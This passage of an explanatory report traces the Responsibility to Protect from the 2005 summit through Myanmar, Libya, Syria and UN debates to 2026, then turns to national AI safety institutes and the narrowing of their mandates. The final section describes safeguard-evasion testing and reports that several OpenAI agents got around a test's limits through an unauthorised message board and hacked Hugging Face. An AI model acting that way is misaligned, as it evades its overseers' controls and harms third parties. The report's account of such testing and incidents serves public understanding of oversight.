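- remove the reference to incitement, which sat badly with the American constitution's protection of free speech;
- add "other large-scale atrocities", partly to prevent legal disputes over whether killings amounted to genocide, and partly to show that R2P did not cover every war crime.

Bolton got much of what he wanted on duties. The draft's "obligation" on the international community to use peaceful means became a "responsibility" in the final text. On force, the leaders said only that they were "prepared to take collective action", case by case. They kept the reference to incitement and did not add "other large-scale atrocities". They mentioned collective action only through the Council and said nothing either way about acting without it, so the United States had not conceded that such action was ruled out.

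Evans gives most of the credit for the agreement to sub-Saharan African governments, led by South Africa. They told other developing countries that indifference to mass atrocities was a worse sin than intervention. The Canadian prime minister, Paul Martin, also lobbied wavering leaders in person, notably India's. Evans says a small group of developing countries and Russia resisted almost to the end.

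In *International Responsibility as Solidarity*, Kurtz and Murthy (2015) argue that the negotiators gave R2P a new meaning. This may be the biggest change, though a comparison of the wording does not show it. The earlier debate had been about whether others may use force to stop governments that kill their own people. During the talks, delegates came to speak of R2P mainly as solidarity with governments that faced violence from rebels and militias. They left the problem of murderous governments largely to the Council to settle case by case. Kurtz and Murthy think this made agreement possible. It also fits the later use of R2P to justify peacekeeping missions that host governments had accepted.

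### Was it "R2P lite"?

Thomas Weiss, a political scientist who had co-led the commission's research team, called the result "R2P lite", mainly because the summit text made the use of force depend on the Security Council's approval. Evans thinks such criticism has no substance. He admits the wording of the two paragraphs was a "dog's breakfast", but thinks all the critical themes survived and the most important loss was the criteria for using force.

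Weiss is right about the hardest cases. If a government commits atrocities and has a permanent member of the Council as an ally, the summit text gives the victims nothing new. The commission had not offered them much more. Its fallbacks included no new legal power, and its remark about states using "other means" was a warning, not permission. Evans himself now finds that passage "rather tortured". Governments that rejected it in 2005 lost a useful way to put pressure on the Council, but hardly an alternative to the Council.

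The criteria were a more serious loss, as Evans says. The High-level Panel hoped that if governments always had to answer the same five questions, such as whether force was the last resort, they would find it easier to agree and harder to use a rescue as cover for something else. It did not expect the criteria to produce agreement automatically. Both the states that wanted to intervene and those that feared intervention could have used such a list. Without it, each case depends on what the Council's members can negotiate at the time.

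Luck calls the phrase "R2P lite" a rush to judgment, arguing that the summit text added things the 2001 version lacked, such as the promises on populations and incitement. He also counts the leaders' support for a UN early warning system as an addition, although the commission had itself discussed early warning. He adds that how people judge the text depends on whether they think R2P is mainly about preventing atrocities or about justifying a military response to them. Michael Doyle, in the New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum*, takes a middle view, saying that the summit text both allows more people to be protected and limits intervention.

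Evans's account of the losses leaves out natural catastrophes. Within three years governments were arguing about that omission, and Evans was closely involved.

### The cyclone in Myanmar

Cyclone Nargis hit the Irrawaddy delta in Myanmar in early May 2008. It killed about 140,000 people and severely affected between 1.5 and 2 million. The country's military rulers were preparing for a referendum on a new constitution and feared outside influence. They took three days to ask for international help. Even then they refused visas to foreign aid workers, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a Qatari rescue team. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015) traces the dispute that followed, using public records and interviews with diplomats.

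On 7 May Kouchner, by now France's foreign minister, proposed that the Security Council use the responsibility to protect to authorise the delivery of aid and impose it on the government. The French ambassador to the UN said that France "could send men", since its navy would soon be off the coast. President Nicolas Sarkozy did not publicly support either of them.

Kouchner's supporters gave three different reasons. Axworthy argued that it makes no moral difference whether innocent people die by the machete or from a hunger or cholera epidemic that outsiders could have prevented. Ramesh Thakur, a former member of the commission, pointed out that its report had included natural catastrophes. Neither argument relied on the summit text, the only version governments had accepted. Evans argued from that text, suggesting that the generals' refusal of help might be grave enough to count as a crime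 against humanity, one of the four crimes. But he and Thakur warned that invoking R2P could damage the fragile agreement behind it.

Most governments opposed Kouchner, though they disagreed about what to do instead.

| Position | Who took it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoke R2P and impose the aid | Kouchner and the French ambassador, Axworthy | The government had manifestly failed to protect its people |
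| Press hard, but leave R2P out of it | Britain, Germany, the United States, Australia | R2P did not cover natural disasters, or mentioning it would harden the generals' resistance |
| Leave it to the region | China, Russia, South Africa, Indonesia and other Southeast Asian states | The disaster did not threaten international peace |

The British ambassador said that R2P did not apply to natural disasters, while the foreign secretary, David Miliband, said that every UN instrument should be available, including military force. A government could thus exclude the case from R2P and still consider coercion, because the Council's power to act comes from the UN Charter and does not depend on R2P.

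China's representative illustrated the opposite worry by comparing the cyclone to the 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people in France. The comparison is weak, since France did not turn away foreign doctors, but it shows why governments wanted a firm boundary. If a poor response to a natural disaster could justify intervention, many of them might one day face it themselves.

The French proposal made little progress. The Council agreed to hear a briefing from the UN's head of humanitarian affairs, John Holmes, but rejected even a statement calling on Myanmar to allow unhindered access. On 23 May the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, met the head of the junta, Than Shwe, who agreed to let foreign aid workers in. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), of which Myanmar is a member, then helped to coordinate the relief.

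Observers disagree about whether Kouchner's threat helped. Thomas Matussek, then Germany's ambassador to the UN, told Junk that French rhetoric delayed the aid by several weeks. The scholar Jürgen Haacke believes that it increased the pressure on the generals and pushed ASEAN into its role as a go-between. Both claims are hard to test because nobody knows what the generals would have done without the threat. But they were suspicious of foreigners long before Kouchner spoke, so he seems unlikely to have caused the whole delay by himself.

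The list of crimes clearly affected the debate, but its effect on the result is much less clear. China and Russia could veto any resolution, and they objected to the Council dealing with Myanmar at all. If the summit text had included natural catastrophes, Kouchner would have had a better legal argument, but the outcome would very likely have been the same.

The list may nevertheless have made it easier for others to avoid the real issue. Kouchner complained that the generals were keeping food and doctors from the storm's survivors, and Evans asked whether that refusal was a crime. Once diplomats began to debate whether R2P covered natural disasters, they could say no without answering Evans's question. Junk notes that framing the case this way helped the junta. A definition based on crimes invites this evasion, because in a catastrophe like this one some people die from the storm and others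 from the government's decisions, and it takes an investigation to separate them.

The dispute settled the limits of R2P for some time. Junk found that in later UN debates governments cited Myanmar as an example of how not to use R2P, and none defended Kouchner's position. By 2010 most states in a discussion on disaster relief accepted that R2P gave no right to intervene after a natural disaster.

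### "Narrow but deep"

Luck had become special adviser only a few months before the cyclone. He found support for R2P slipping. Several leading diplomats from developing countries told him that they had "killed" or "buried" it in 2005, meaning that they had defeated the idea of a right to intervene. He decided to take the subject back to the full General Assembly and to reassure its members first.

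His formula for doing so was "narrow but deep". R2P would cover only the four crimes, but the UN could use a wide range of tools to prevent or stop them. Luck (2008), *The United Nations and the Responsibility to Protect*, explains the formula by comparing R2P with human security and humanitarian intervention. Human security covers far more threats, from HIV/AIDS to shortages of water and energy, but does not offer such specific policies. Humanitarian intervention also deals with atrocities, but concentrates on coercion and lacks R2P's emphasis on helping states meet their own duties.

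Luck then drafted Ban's January 2009 report to the Assembly, *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect*. It arranged the contents of paragraphs 138 and 139 under three pillars.

| Pillar | Who must act | Examples of what it involves |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | Each government, for the people on its territory | Preventing the four crimes and incitement to commit them |
| International assistance | Other governments and the UN, with the state's consent | Help with courts, policing and human rights; peacekeepers sent before fighting starts, as in Macedonia; military help against armed groups, as in Sierra Leone |
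| Timely and decisive response | UN members, when a government is manifestly failing | Mediation, sanctions and, if the Security Council agrees, force |

The commissioners had sorted responsibilities by task (preventing, reacting and rebuilding), whereas Luck sorted them by who has to act. This made it harder for a government to treat R2P as something others might do to it. The assistance pillar took the most interpretation. Luck writes that the summit text does not state it clearly in any one place, so he had to piece it together phrase by phrase and ask delegates what they had meant.

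Ban's report also set the limit that governments had defended over Myanmar, stating that R2P applied only to the four crimes unless member states decided otherwise. Ban warned that extending it to other calamities, such as HIV/AIDS, climate change or the response to natural disasters, would undermine the 2005 agreement and stretch the concept until it was no longer of practical use. The concern about stretching the concept resembles Roland Paris's objection to the broad definition of human security. But protecting the agreement was probably more important to Ban, who wanted to keep 192 governments behind a text that some already regretted.

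Luck had given another reason for leaving out the cyclone. Existing standards on human rights, humanitarian access and displaced people already applied to the survivors, and he could not see what R2P would add. That is reasonable, but the same is true of genocide, which states had promised to prevent in a 1948 treaty. Luck himself argues that R2P helps create the political will to enforce existing rules, and that could have helped the people of the delta too. His worry about losing support is the better argument for leaving out the cyclone.

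The deep part of the formula restored some of the broad agenda. Luck included development, human rights, better government and the rule of law under the assistance pillar, on the grounds that they make atrocities less likely. The UN's R2P staff can therefore consider poverty as a possible cause of a massacre, but not as a harm in its own right. They still have very many countries to consider, and the list of four crimes does not help them decide where to start.

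The Assembly debated Ban's report in July 2009. Its president, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, a former foreign minister of Nicaragua, asked whether the strong would ever apply R2P to anyone but the weak. Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and North Korea were similarly sceptical. Most developing countries, including nearly all the African ones, were not, and India and Indonesia were more favourable than they had been in 2005. Guatemala then drafted a short resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus. In it, governments took note of the report and agreed to keep considering the subject, but did not endorse the three pillars.

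## The responsibility to protect in practice, from Libya to 2026

In February 2011, less than two years after the General Assembly's first debate on R2P, protests against Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, grew into an armed revolt. Security forces fired on demonstrators, some army units changed sides, and Libya's diplomats at the UN broke with their government. Diplomats had argued that R2P did not cover the harm that followed the cyclone in Myanmar, but hardly anyone could argue that about Libya, where a government was killing its own citizens. Libya was therefore a good test of whether limiting R2P to a short list of crimes was enough to make it work.

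### From Benghazi to the fall of Gaddafi

On 26 February the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which reminded the Libyan authorities of their responsibility to protect their population, imposed an arms embargo, froze assets and referred the case to the International Criminal Court. The killing continued, and by mid-March Gaddafi's troops were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, which had more than half a million people. The Independent's *Are our MPs really saying we should have left the citizens* quotes Gaddafi's promises to rid the city of "rats and cockroaches" and to show no mercy.

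The Arab League, to which Libya belonged, asked the Council on 12 March for a no-fly zone. Five days later the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the Council that perhaps only hours remained. Ten members voted for resolution 1973, none against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The main decisions are fairly clear in the UN (2011) record of the meeting, but they left important points open.

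| What the Council decided | What it left open |
|---|---|
| States may take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack, including in Benghazi | Whether they could attack the country's leaders or help the rebels |
| No foreign occupation force in any part of Libya | Whether military advisers could join the rebels on the ground |
| A ban on flights, except for aid and similar purposes | How much bombing states could do to enforce it |
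| States must tell the secretary-general what measures they take | When the permission would end, and who would judge whether states had exceeded it |

The governments that abstained noticed the gaps. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had answered his questions about who would enforce the resolution and what the limits would be, and India's representative made a similar complaint. Brazil's representative thought the measures went beyond what the Arab League had requested and might do civilians more harm than good. China's representative said China had let the resolution pass because of the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

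Adams (2014) notes in *Libya and the Responsibility to Protect* that the Council had never used R2P to authorise coercive action against a UN member before Libya. But the Council used only part of the 2005 commitment. *Libya and Responsibility to Protect*, in Ethics & International Affairs, points out that the Council mentioned Libya's responsibility to its own people but not any responsibility of other states to help them. Resolution 1973 permitted states to act but did not oblige them to, as American negotiators had wanted in 2005.

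American, British and French aircraft began bombing on 19 March and stopped the column outside Benghazi. NATO then took command. If the aim was to save Benghazi, the intervention achieved it within days, but the campaign went on for seven months. NATO aircraft struck tanks, command centres and Gaddafi's compounds across the country. Britain, France and Italy sent advisers to the rebels, and France and Qatar sent weapons. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. The African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks that month. Gaddafi accepted, but the rebels refused any plan that left him in office. Tripoli fell in August, and rebel fighters killed Gaddafi on 20 October.

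Lord Richards, who headed the British armed forces at the time, later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee how the aim had grown. The reasoning was that protecting civilians meant dealing with the regime, which probably meant changing it. He had tried to build pauses into the campaign so that politics could take over, but the politicians made little use of them.

*The Responsibility to Protect after Libya & Syria* (Welsh, 2016) describes a dilemma for outside forces that intervene to protect civilians. If they leave as soon as the immediate danger has passed, the government may start killing again. If they stay to remove the cause of the danger, they exceed their mandate and make other governments reluctant to grant another. The Security Council's phrase "all necessary measures" did not resolve this dilemma, because what is necessary depends on whether the aim is to protect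 civilians only from the immediate danger or permanently.

### Did the bombing save lives?

In September 2016, Britain's Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the government had overstated the threat to civilians in Libya and drifted into an "opportunist policy of regime change". The government replied in November that the action had undoubtedly saved lives, according to Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention*. In The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report*, the commentator H. A. Hellyer accepted much of the committee's criticism of British planning but thought it had badly underestimated Gaddafi. Few people who were in Libya in 2011, on either side, would have agreed that he posed little danger.

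In 2013, the political scientist Alan Kuperman made the most detailed case against the intervention, estimating that it had prolonged the war about sixfold and raised the death toll at least sevenfold. Critics also point out that Gaddafi's troops had retaken other towns, such as Ajdabiya, without massacring the inhabitants. Juppé had cited the violent reconquest of those towns as evidence of the danger.

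Nobody can settle this by counting, because the answer depends on how many people would have died in Benghazi if the troops had entered it. Welsh cites Roland Paris, the critic of human security, on this problem. When a preventive operation succeeds, the harm doesn't happen, so supporters have to rely on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, while the costs are visible to everyone. Paris expects people to give more weight to the costs even when an operation achieves its aim.

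In the first week, Gaddafi's threats and his troops' record of firing on protesters were good reasons to stop the column, even though a massacre was never certain. Most of the deaths that Kuperman attributes to the intervention came in the seven months that followed, when NATO was helping one side win a civil war. The Council had not clearly approved that part of the campaign, and the case for it is much weaker.

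Welsh adds that people tend to judge such operations by whether the country becomes stable. In Libya, rival governments and militias fought for control for years, and the intervening states had made little preparation for the aftermath. Governments had left rebuilding out of the 2005 text.

### Brazil's proposal

The governments that had abstained felt misled, and so did at least one that had voted in favour. South Africa's president, Jacob Zuma, accused NATO of abusing the resolution to change the regime. In November 2011 Brazil, then a member of the Council, circulated a short paper on "responsibility while protecting". Brazil did not reject R2P. It wanted states that use force in its name to accept some rules:

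- governments should exhaust peaceful means first;
- the Council should authorise force only after weighing the likely consequences;
- the force should stay within the mandate and do less harm than it prevents;
- the Council should monitor how states carry out its resolutions and hold them to account.

Much of Brazil's proposal resembles the criteria that the 2001 commission proposed and governments removed in 2005, with monitoring added. Western diplomats were unenthusiastic about it. They worried that a rule to try every peaceful measure first would delay action until the victims were dead, and they did not want the Council supervising their countries' military operations. Brazil softened its position in 2012 and then largely stopped promoting the idea. In *Responsible Protection* (2012), Ruan Zongze, a scholar at a Chinese foreign ministry institute, proposed similar conditions.

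Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the commission, took the proposal seriously. In *R2P and RWP After Libya and Syria* (2012), he acknowledged that cooperation in the Council had fallen from a high point in early 2011 to a very low one a year later. Welsh later suggested that the Council could attach reporting duties and "sunset clauses" to mandates, so that they would expire unless renewed. Peacekeeping mandates already work in a similar way. A 90-day limit would have forced NATO's members to return to the Council in June 2011 and defend their campaign. They might have lost the vote, which explains why governments that expect to carry out such campaigns have never favoured the idea.

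### The vetoes on Syria

In March 2011, as the bombing of Libya began, the Syrian government started shooting protesters. On 4 October Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the violence and threatened further measures. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia later vetoed more than a dozen other drafts on Syria, often together with China, including one in May 2014 that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. By 2016, Jennifer Welsh writes, the war had killed over a quarter of a million people and driven more than ten million from their homes.

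Russia had reasons besides Libya for its vetoes on Syria. Syria was an ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval base, and Russia and China had already jointly vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, years before the intervention in Libya. Libya's effect is easier to see in the abstentions of Brazil, India and South Africa on the October draft, because all three had much less at stake in Syria than Russia did.

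The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2020), a New York organisation that promotes R2P, blames the Council rather than R2P for the failure in Syria, because a norm cannot act by itself. That is true, but Edward Luck, the UN's first special adviser on R2P, had defended the idea as a way of creating the political will to enforce existing law. If that will was missing in the worst case of the decade, R2P fell short at what its defenders say it is for. Supporters who credit the norm when the Council acts also cannot blame only the members when it does not.

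The Council could still act on Syria in some cases. In 2013 it agreed on the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. In July 2014 Russia accepted a measure that allowed UN agencies to bring aid over four border crossings after only notifying the Syrian government. Bernard Kouchner had wanted almost exactly this for Myanmar in 2008. But Russia later used the threat of its veto to reduce the crossings to one, and ended the arrangement with a veto in 2023.

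### Who decides whether a crime is taking place?

Governments had adopted the list of four crimes partly to prevent arguments over which cases counted. Welsh thinks the list should in theory make agreement easier, but finds that disputes have continued. Governments agree that the list covers crimes against humanity but disagree about whether anyone is committing them in a given case.

Even supporters of R2P disagreed about Sri Lanka in 2009, when civilians were trapped between the army and the Tamil Tiger rebels. Some thought the government was committing atrocities against the civilians, while others thought it was lawfully defending its population against terrorism. In May 2012 gunmen killed more than a hundred people, about half of them children, in the Syrian town of Houla. A UN commission of inquiry could not at first establish who was responsible. In August it concluded that government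 forces and allied militia had carried out the killings, but by then the Security Council was deadlocked. When France showed the Council photographs of alleged torture in Syria, some members dismissed them as not credible.

The political scientist Robert Pape has proposed a simpler, numerical threshold, under which governments would consider force only after several thousand civilians had died. This would spare diplomats some arguments about intent, although they would still argue about the death toll. Welsh objects that it rules out military action to prevent a massacre. Under Pape's rule, the Council would have had to wait until several thousand civilians had died before considering force to protect Benghazi.

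Some governments would prefer an impartial body to decide when atrocities are under way. France included this in its proposal that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in such cases. Russia and China opposed the proposal, and an impartial finding can also arrive too late, as it did at Houla. In July 2026, 118 UN members supported the initiative, which France now leads with Mexico, but it can only work if the permanent members refrain from using the veto.

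### Six years before Libya, three years after

Research by Maggie Powers gave supporters of R2P a better answer to claims that it was dead after Syria. Powers collected every Security Council resolution, presidential statement and open meeting record from 14 September 2005 to 28 February 2014. She searched them for "responsibility to protect" and equivalent phrases, such as the responsibility of a named government to protect its people, and sorted the references by whether the speaker was for, against or neutral, and by which of the three pillars they concerned.

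In openDemocracy's *The Responsibility to Protect after Libya*, Powers reports that the Security Council referred to R2P in six resolutions in the five and a half years up to and including resolution 1973. In the next three years, it did so in fifteen resolutions and eleven presidential statements. In the later period, 79 states spoke in favour of R2P, 248 times in all. Only five states rejected it: Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. Powers found that the Human Rights Council, a separate UN body, was also referring to R2P more often.

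The Global Centre keeps a similar list, but it has only thirteen resolutions for Powers's second period because it leaves out two she included, on Mali and South Sudan. This small difference doesn't affect the trend. Her limited finding, that governments did not stop using the words after Libya, is solid.

It is less clear how much this language meant. Powers interviewed people involved in drafting and learned that references to a state's primary responsibility had become so common that nobody negotiated over them. She takes this as a sign of acceptance, but it could equally mean that the phrase no longer committed anyone to anything. She also found that Syria and Sudan, whose governments were accused of atrocities, were using the language of the first pillar to justify their own policies, and a government can sincerely claim that crushing a revolt protects its population.

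### The hundredth resolution

The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations Security Council Resolutions and Presidential Statements* lists a resolution on South Sudan, dated 29 May 2026, as the hundredth to refer to R2P.

| Period | Resolutions on the list | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 4 | Central Africa, Darfur, civilians in war |
| 2011–2013 | 13 | Libya, Central African Republic, and one each on several other countries |
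| 2014–2017 | 46 | South Sudan, Central African Republic, Syria, Darfur and others |
| 2018–2021 | 22 | South Sudan, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Central African Republic and others |
| 2022–May 2026 | 15 | Only South Sudan, Democratic Republic of the Congo and Central African Republic |

The yearly number of Security Council resolutions that refer to the responsibility to protect peaked at thirteen in 2015 and had fallen to three by 2025. Every such resolution since 2022 concerns one of three African countries with UN peacekeepers, and the Council repeats much the same sentence each time it renews a mandate or sanctions there. No resolution referring to the responsibility to protect has concerned Ukraine or Gaza, and none has concerned Sudan since 2018, although a new war broke out there in 2023.

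Most of the hundred resolutions refer only to a government's duty towards its own people. Seven, the last of them in May 2015, mention paragraphs 138 and 139 of the 2005 text, which include the promise of collective action. Six of these cover general subjects such as small arms or the prevention of genocide. The other, from 2006, concerns Darfur. In it, the Council decided to send UN troops but asked for Sudan's consent, which Sudan refused.

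The wording has also become vaguer for two of the three countries. In 2021 the Council reminded the Central African Republic of its duty to protect people from all four crimes, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo of its duty to protect them from war crimes and crimes against humanity. Since 2022 it has referred only to "international crimes" in both cases. The texts on South Sudan, including the hundredth, still name all four.

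A few references to R2P appear in instructions to people in the field. In 2011 the Council told its new mission in South Sudan to help the government fulfil its responsibility to protect, and in 2012 it gave an African-led force in Mali a similar task. But the Council had been ordering peacekeepers to protect civilians since 1999, before the term R2P existed, and it would probably have given much the same orders without it. Resolution 1973 refers to R2P in its preamble, while its permission to use force rests on the UN Charter.

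### The debates of 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly marked R2P's twentieth anniversary with a debate in June and July 2025. Ghana's delegate said that R2P faced a "crisis of confidence" in how governments carried it out, though not in its ideals. IPS's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* reports that two permanent members of the Council were much harsher. Russia, complaining about having abstained in 2011, called R2P a tool that the West used to interfere in other countries, and cited Libya. The United States, whose objection goes back to the 2005 negotiations, called it a dangerous concept that invited selective and politicised action, and said it would not subordinate its sovereignty to shifting norms.

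The UN General Assembly most recently debated the responsibility to protect on 6 July 2026. Fifty governments and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, down from 99 the year before, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). Cabo Verde, Madagascar and Suriname took part for the first time. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States spoke, and Mexico spoke for France. China and Venezuela did not speak, although Venezuela had taken part in every earlier discussion.

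Most speakers supported R2P, and the arguments were about its use. Cuba's delegate objected that there were no clear criteria for who decides when R2P applies, according to the UN's *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* (2026). Cuba has its own reasons to object, since it regards the American embargo as intervention under a humanitarian pretext, but this is a fair description of the 2005 text. Myanmar's government had kept outsiders out in 2008, but now the country's delegate, speaking against the army that seized power in 2021, asked for binding action by the Security Council. He said that more than 8,000 people had died since the coup.

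Gaza was the main subject of complaint. Twenty speakers, on behalf of 68 states, raised the situation there and in the occupied Palestinian territory and argued that R2P would lose credibility if governments applied it selectively. Indonesia's delegate accused Israel of ethnic cleansing, which Israel denies. The United States had repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions demanding a ceasefire.

The charge of double standards is hard to dismiss, but it applies to more than one side. At the 2025 debate, Venezuela made it on behalf of a group of states that includes Russia, which had shielded Syria for over a decade and has invaded Ukraine. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025) also records delegates naming Sudan and Myanmar as neglected cases. Each permanent member protects its friends, as it could under any definition,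 so the narrow definition is not to blame for the double standards. Governments don't dispute that it covers ethnic cleansing.

R2P's small staff is also under pressure. The UN has two special advisers, one on the prevention of genocide and one on R2P, who share an office that watches for early signs of atrocities. In 2025 the secretary-general began a cost-cutting reform called UN80 because the UN was short of money. The states that call themselves the friends of R2P asked that the reform spare the UN's capacity to prevent atrocities. Seventeen speakers for 72 states and the European Union praised the office's work in the General Assembly in 2026. Some wanted it to do more, including issuing public warnings about particular countries, and South Korea asked it for guidance on how new technologies, including AI, could help people incite and plan atrocities. The Assembly also sets the UN's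 budget, however, and praise does not commit it to funding the office. The United States, which owes the largest share of that budget, had told the Assembly that R2P was destabilising.

### Judging a political principle

Welsh, who was the special adviser on R2P from 2013 to 2016, thinks critics use the wrong test. R2P is a political principle that created no new law. Its goal is to protect people from four crimes, but it doesn't specify how, so the absence of military intervention doesn't prove that it failed. She asks governments only to meet a "duty of conduct", which means identifying when atrocities are happening or about to happen and deliberating on what to do.

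By that standard Welsh sees real progress. More than fifty governments had appointed an official to coordinate atrocity prevention, and the UN had published a framework for spotting the risks. In Guinea, after soldiers massacred protesters in September 2009, neighbouring states and the UN responded with mediation, an arms embargo, travel bans and the threat of prosecution, and the killing did not resume. She also argues that R2P has made it more embarrassing for the Council to do nothing, and cites the General Assembly's unusual public rebuke of the Council over Syria in August 2012.

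The legal scholar Fowler (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strong Brand Weak Norm*, arguing that the version of R2P governments adopted gives no answer to a future Rwanda or Kosovo. It obliges nobody to act when the Security Council is unwilling, as over Rwanda, and has no rule for a deadlocked Council, as over Kosovo. Fowler thinks a stronger version is unlikely now that power is spreading beyond the West.

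Welsh is right that consistent intervention is an unfair test, because governments never promised it, but her own standard is too easy to pass. The Council identified crimes in Syria and deliberated about them for years, so it arguably met much of the duty of conduct while the war went on. Guinea is a better argument for R2P, but it raises the same difficulty as Benghazi, since nobody knows whether the killing would have resumed without international action. Fowler's two cases prompted the question Kofi Annan asked in 1999, and the record since Libya supports Fowler on them. The Council has not authorised force to protect people from their own government, against that government's will, since the spring of 2011.

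Some governments are now seeking firmer duties through a new treaty. In November 2024 the General Assembly's legal committee agreed by consensus to start negotiations on a treaty to prevent and punish crimes against humanity, and in the 2026 debate 12 speakers representing 72 states and the European Union supported it. Genocide and war crimes are already covered by treaties. The new one would oblige the states that ratified it to pass laws and prosecute offenders, but it would not change the Security Council veto.

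## National AI safety institutes and the narrowing of their mandates

On 2 November 2023 the British government opened the first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. By the summer of 2025 both governments had removed "safety" from their institutes' names, presenting the change as a shift in focus to fewer, more serious risks. The British institute nevertheless kept most of its work and funding. The American institute, which never had much funding, has lost two directors in 2026, and its staff now answer informally to the White House.

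### What an institute does, and what it cannot do

Governments set up the institutes to address what policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma: nobody knows what harm a new technology will do, and by the time people know, it is too embedded to change easily. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presents the British, American and Singaporean bodies as attempts to gather evidence early enough to use it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes the institutes as the first institutional model of AI governance to take hold worldwide, and an international network now links them.

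An institute's testers often begin by asking a model questions about a dangerous field, such as virology or hacking, and comparing its answers with those of experts. They may then give it software tools and a goal inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system, and watch how it acts on its own. They also try to get around the developer's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Afterwards they report their findings to the company and sometimes to ministers or the public.

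This testing depends on the company's goodwill. Under the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and had no responsibility for release decisions. Companies had only pledged to give its testers access. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with American road safety, where government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. An AI institute can test a model if the developer gives it access, but it can't set the standard or block a release.

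Weak powers have an advantage, because a firm will probably show more to a tester who cannot fine it. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell one another, and the British government hoped the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, wrote to the US Senate with allies as varied as Consumer Reports and the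 Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm to ask for binding standards and mandatory independent audits.

### Britain: a new name and mostly the old work

The British institute's first definition of its subject was about as broad as UNDP's definition of human security. Ministers defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they fell on one person or the whole world. The harms could be "physical, psychological, social, or economic". The institute planned to begin with tests in four areas:

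- uses of AI that could help criminals or attackers, including weapons, cybercrime, persuasion and disinformation;
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological harm and damage to democracy;
- the strength of developers' safeguards;
- loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain an AI system.

The UK AI Safety Institute's mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, was narrower than its definition of AI safety. The mission gave staff a rough way to choose between projects, which the 1994 Human Development Report had not offered. Harms that nobody expected came ahead of harms that everybody knew about, so biased hiring software, already well known in 2023, would rank lower.

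The institute still did some work on bias. In early 2024 it reported a test in which language models gave career advice to fictional teenagers. One model suggested becoming a diplomat far more often when the teenager's parents were well off.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including the creation of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

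| | November 2023 | February 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| Purpose | To minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI | To understand the most serious risks | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI |
| Harms ministers named | Weapons, cybercrime, disinformation, bias, privacy, psychological harm, loss of control and others | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | None in the one-line mission |
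| Harms they ruled out | None | Bias and freedom of speech | None in the one-line mission |
| Power over companies | None | None | None |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | The same | Cabinet Office, since July |

Kyle's two statements can't both be quite right, since the institute had planned to test for bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made a claim that is easier to defend, that its focus had been on security "from the start". The 2023 paper had placed both safety and security in scope, but it used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, while Kyle used it to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI. Kyle's department gave the same examples as he did when it explained the name to Onwurah's committee (DSIT, 2025). All of them involve deliberate misuse of AI, and none involves loss of control.

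The staff took the new name less literally. By October 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd, was listing "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects in an answer (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the latest advances (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). In a Danish newspaper report on the letter, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) writes that developers risk losing control of an accelerating technology and that the letter alarmed the prime minister.

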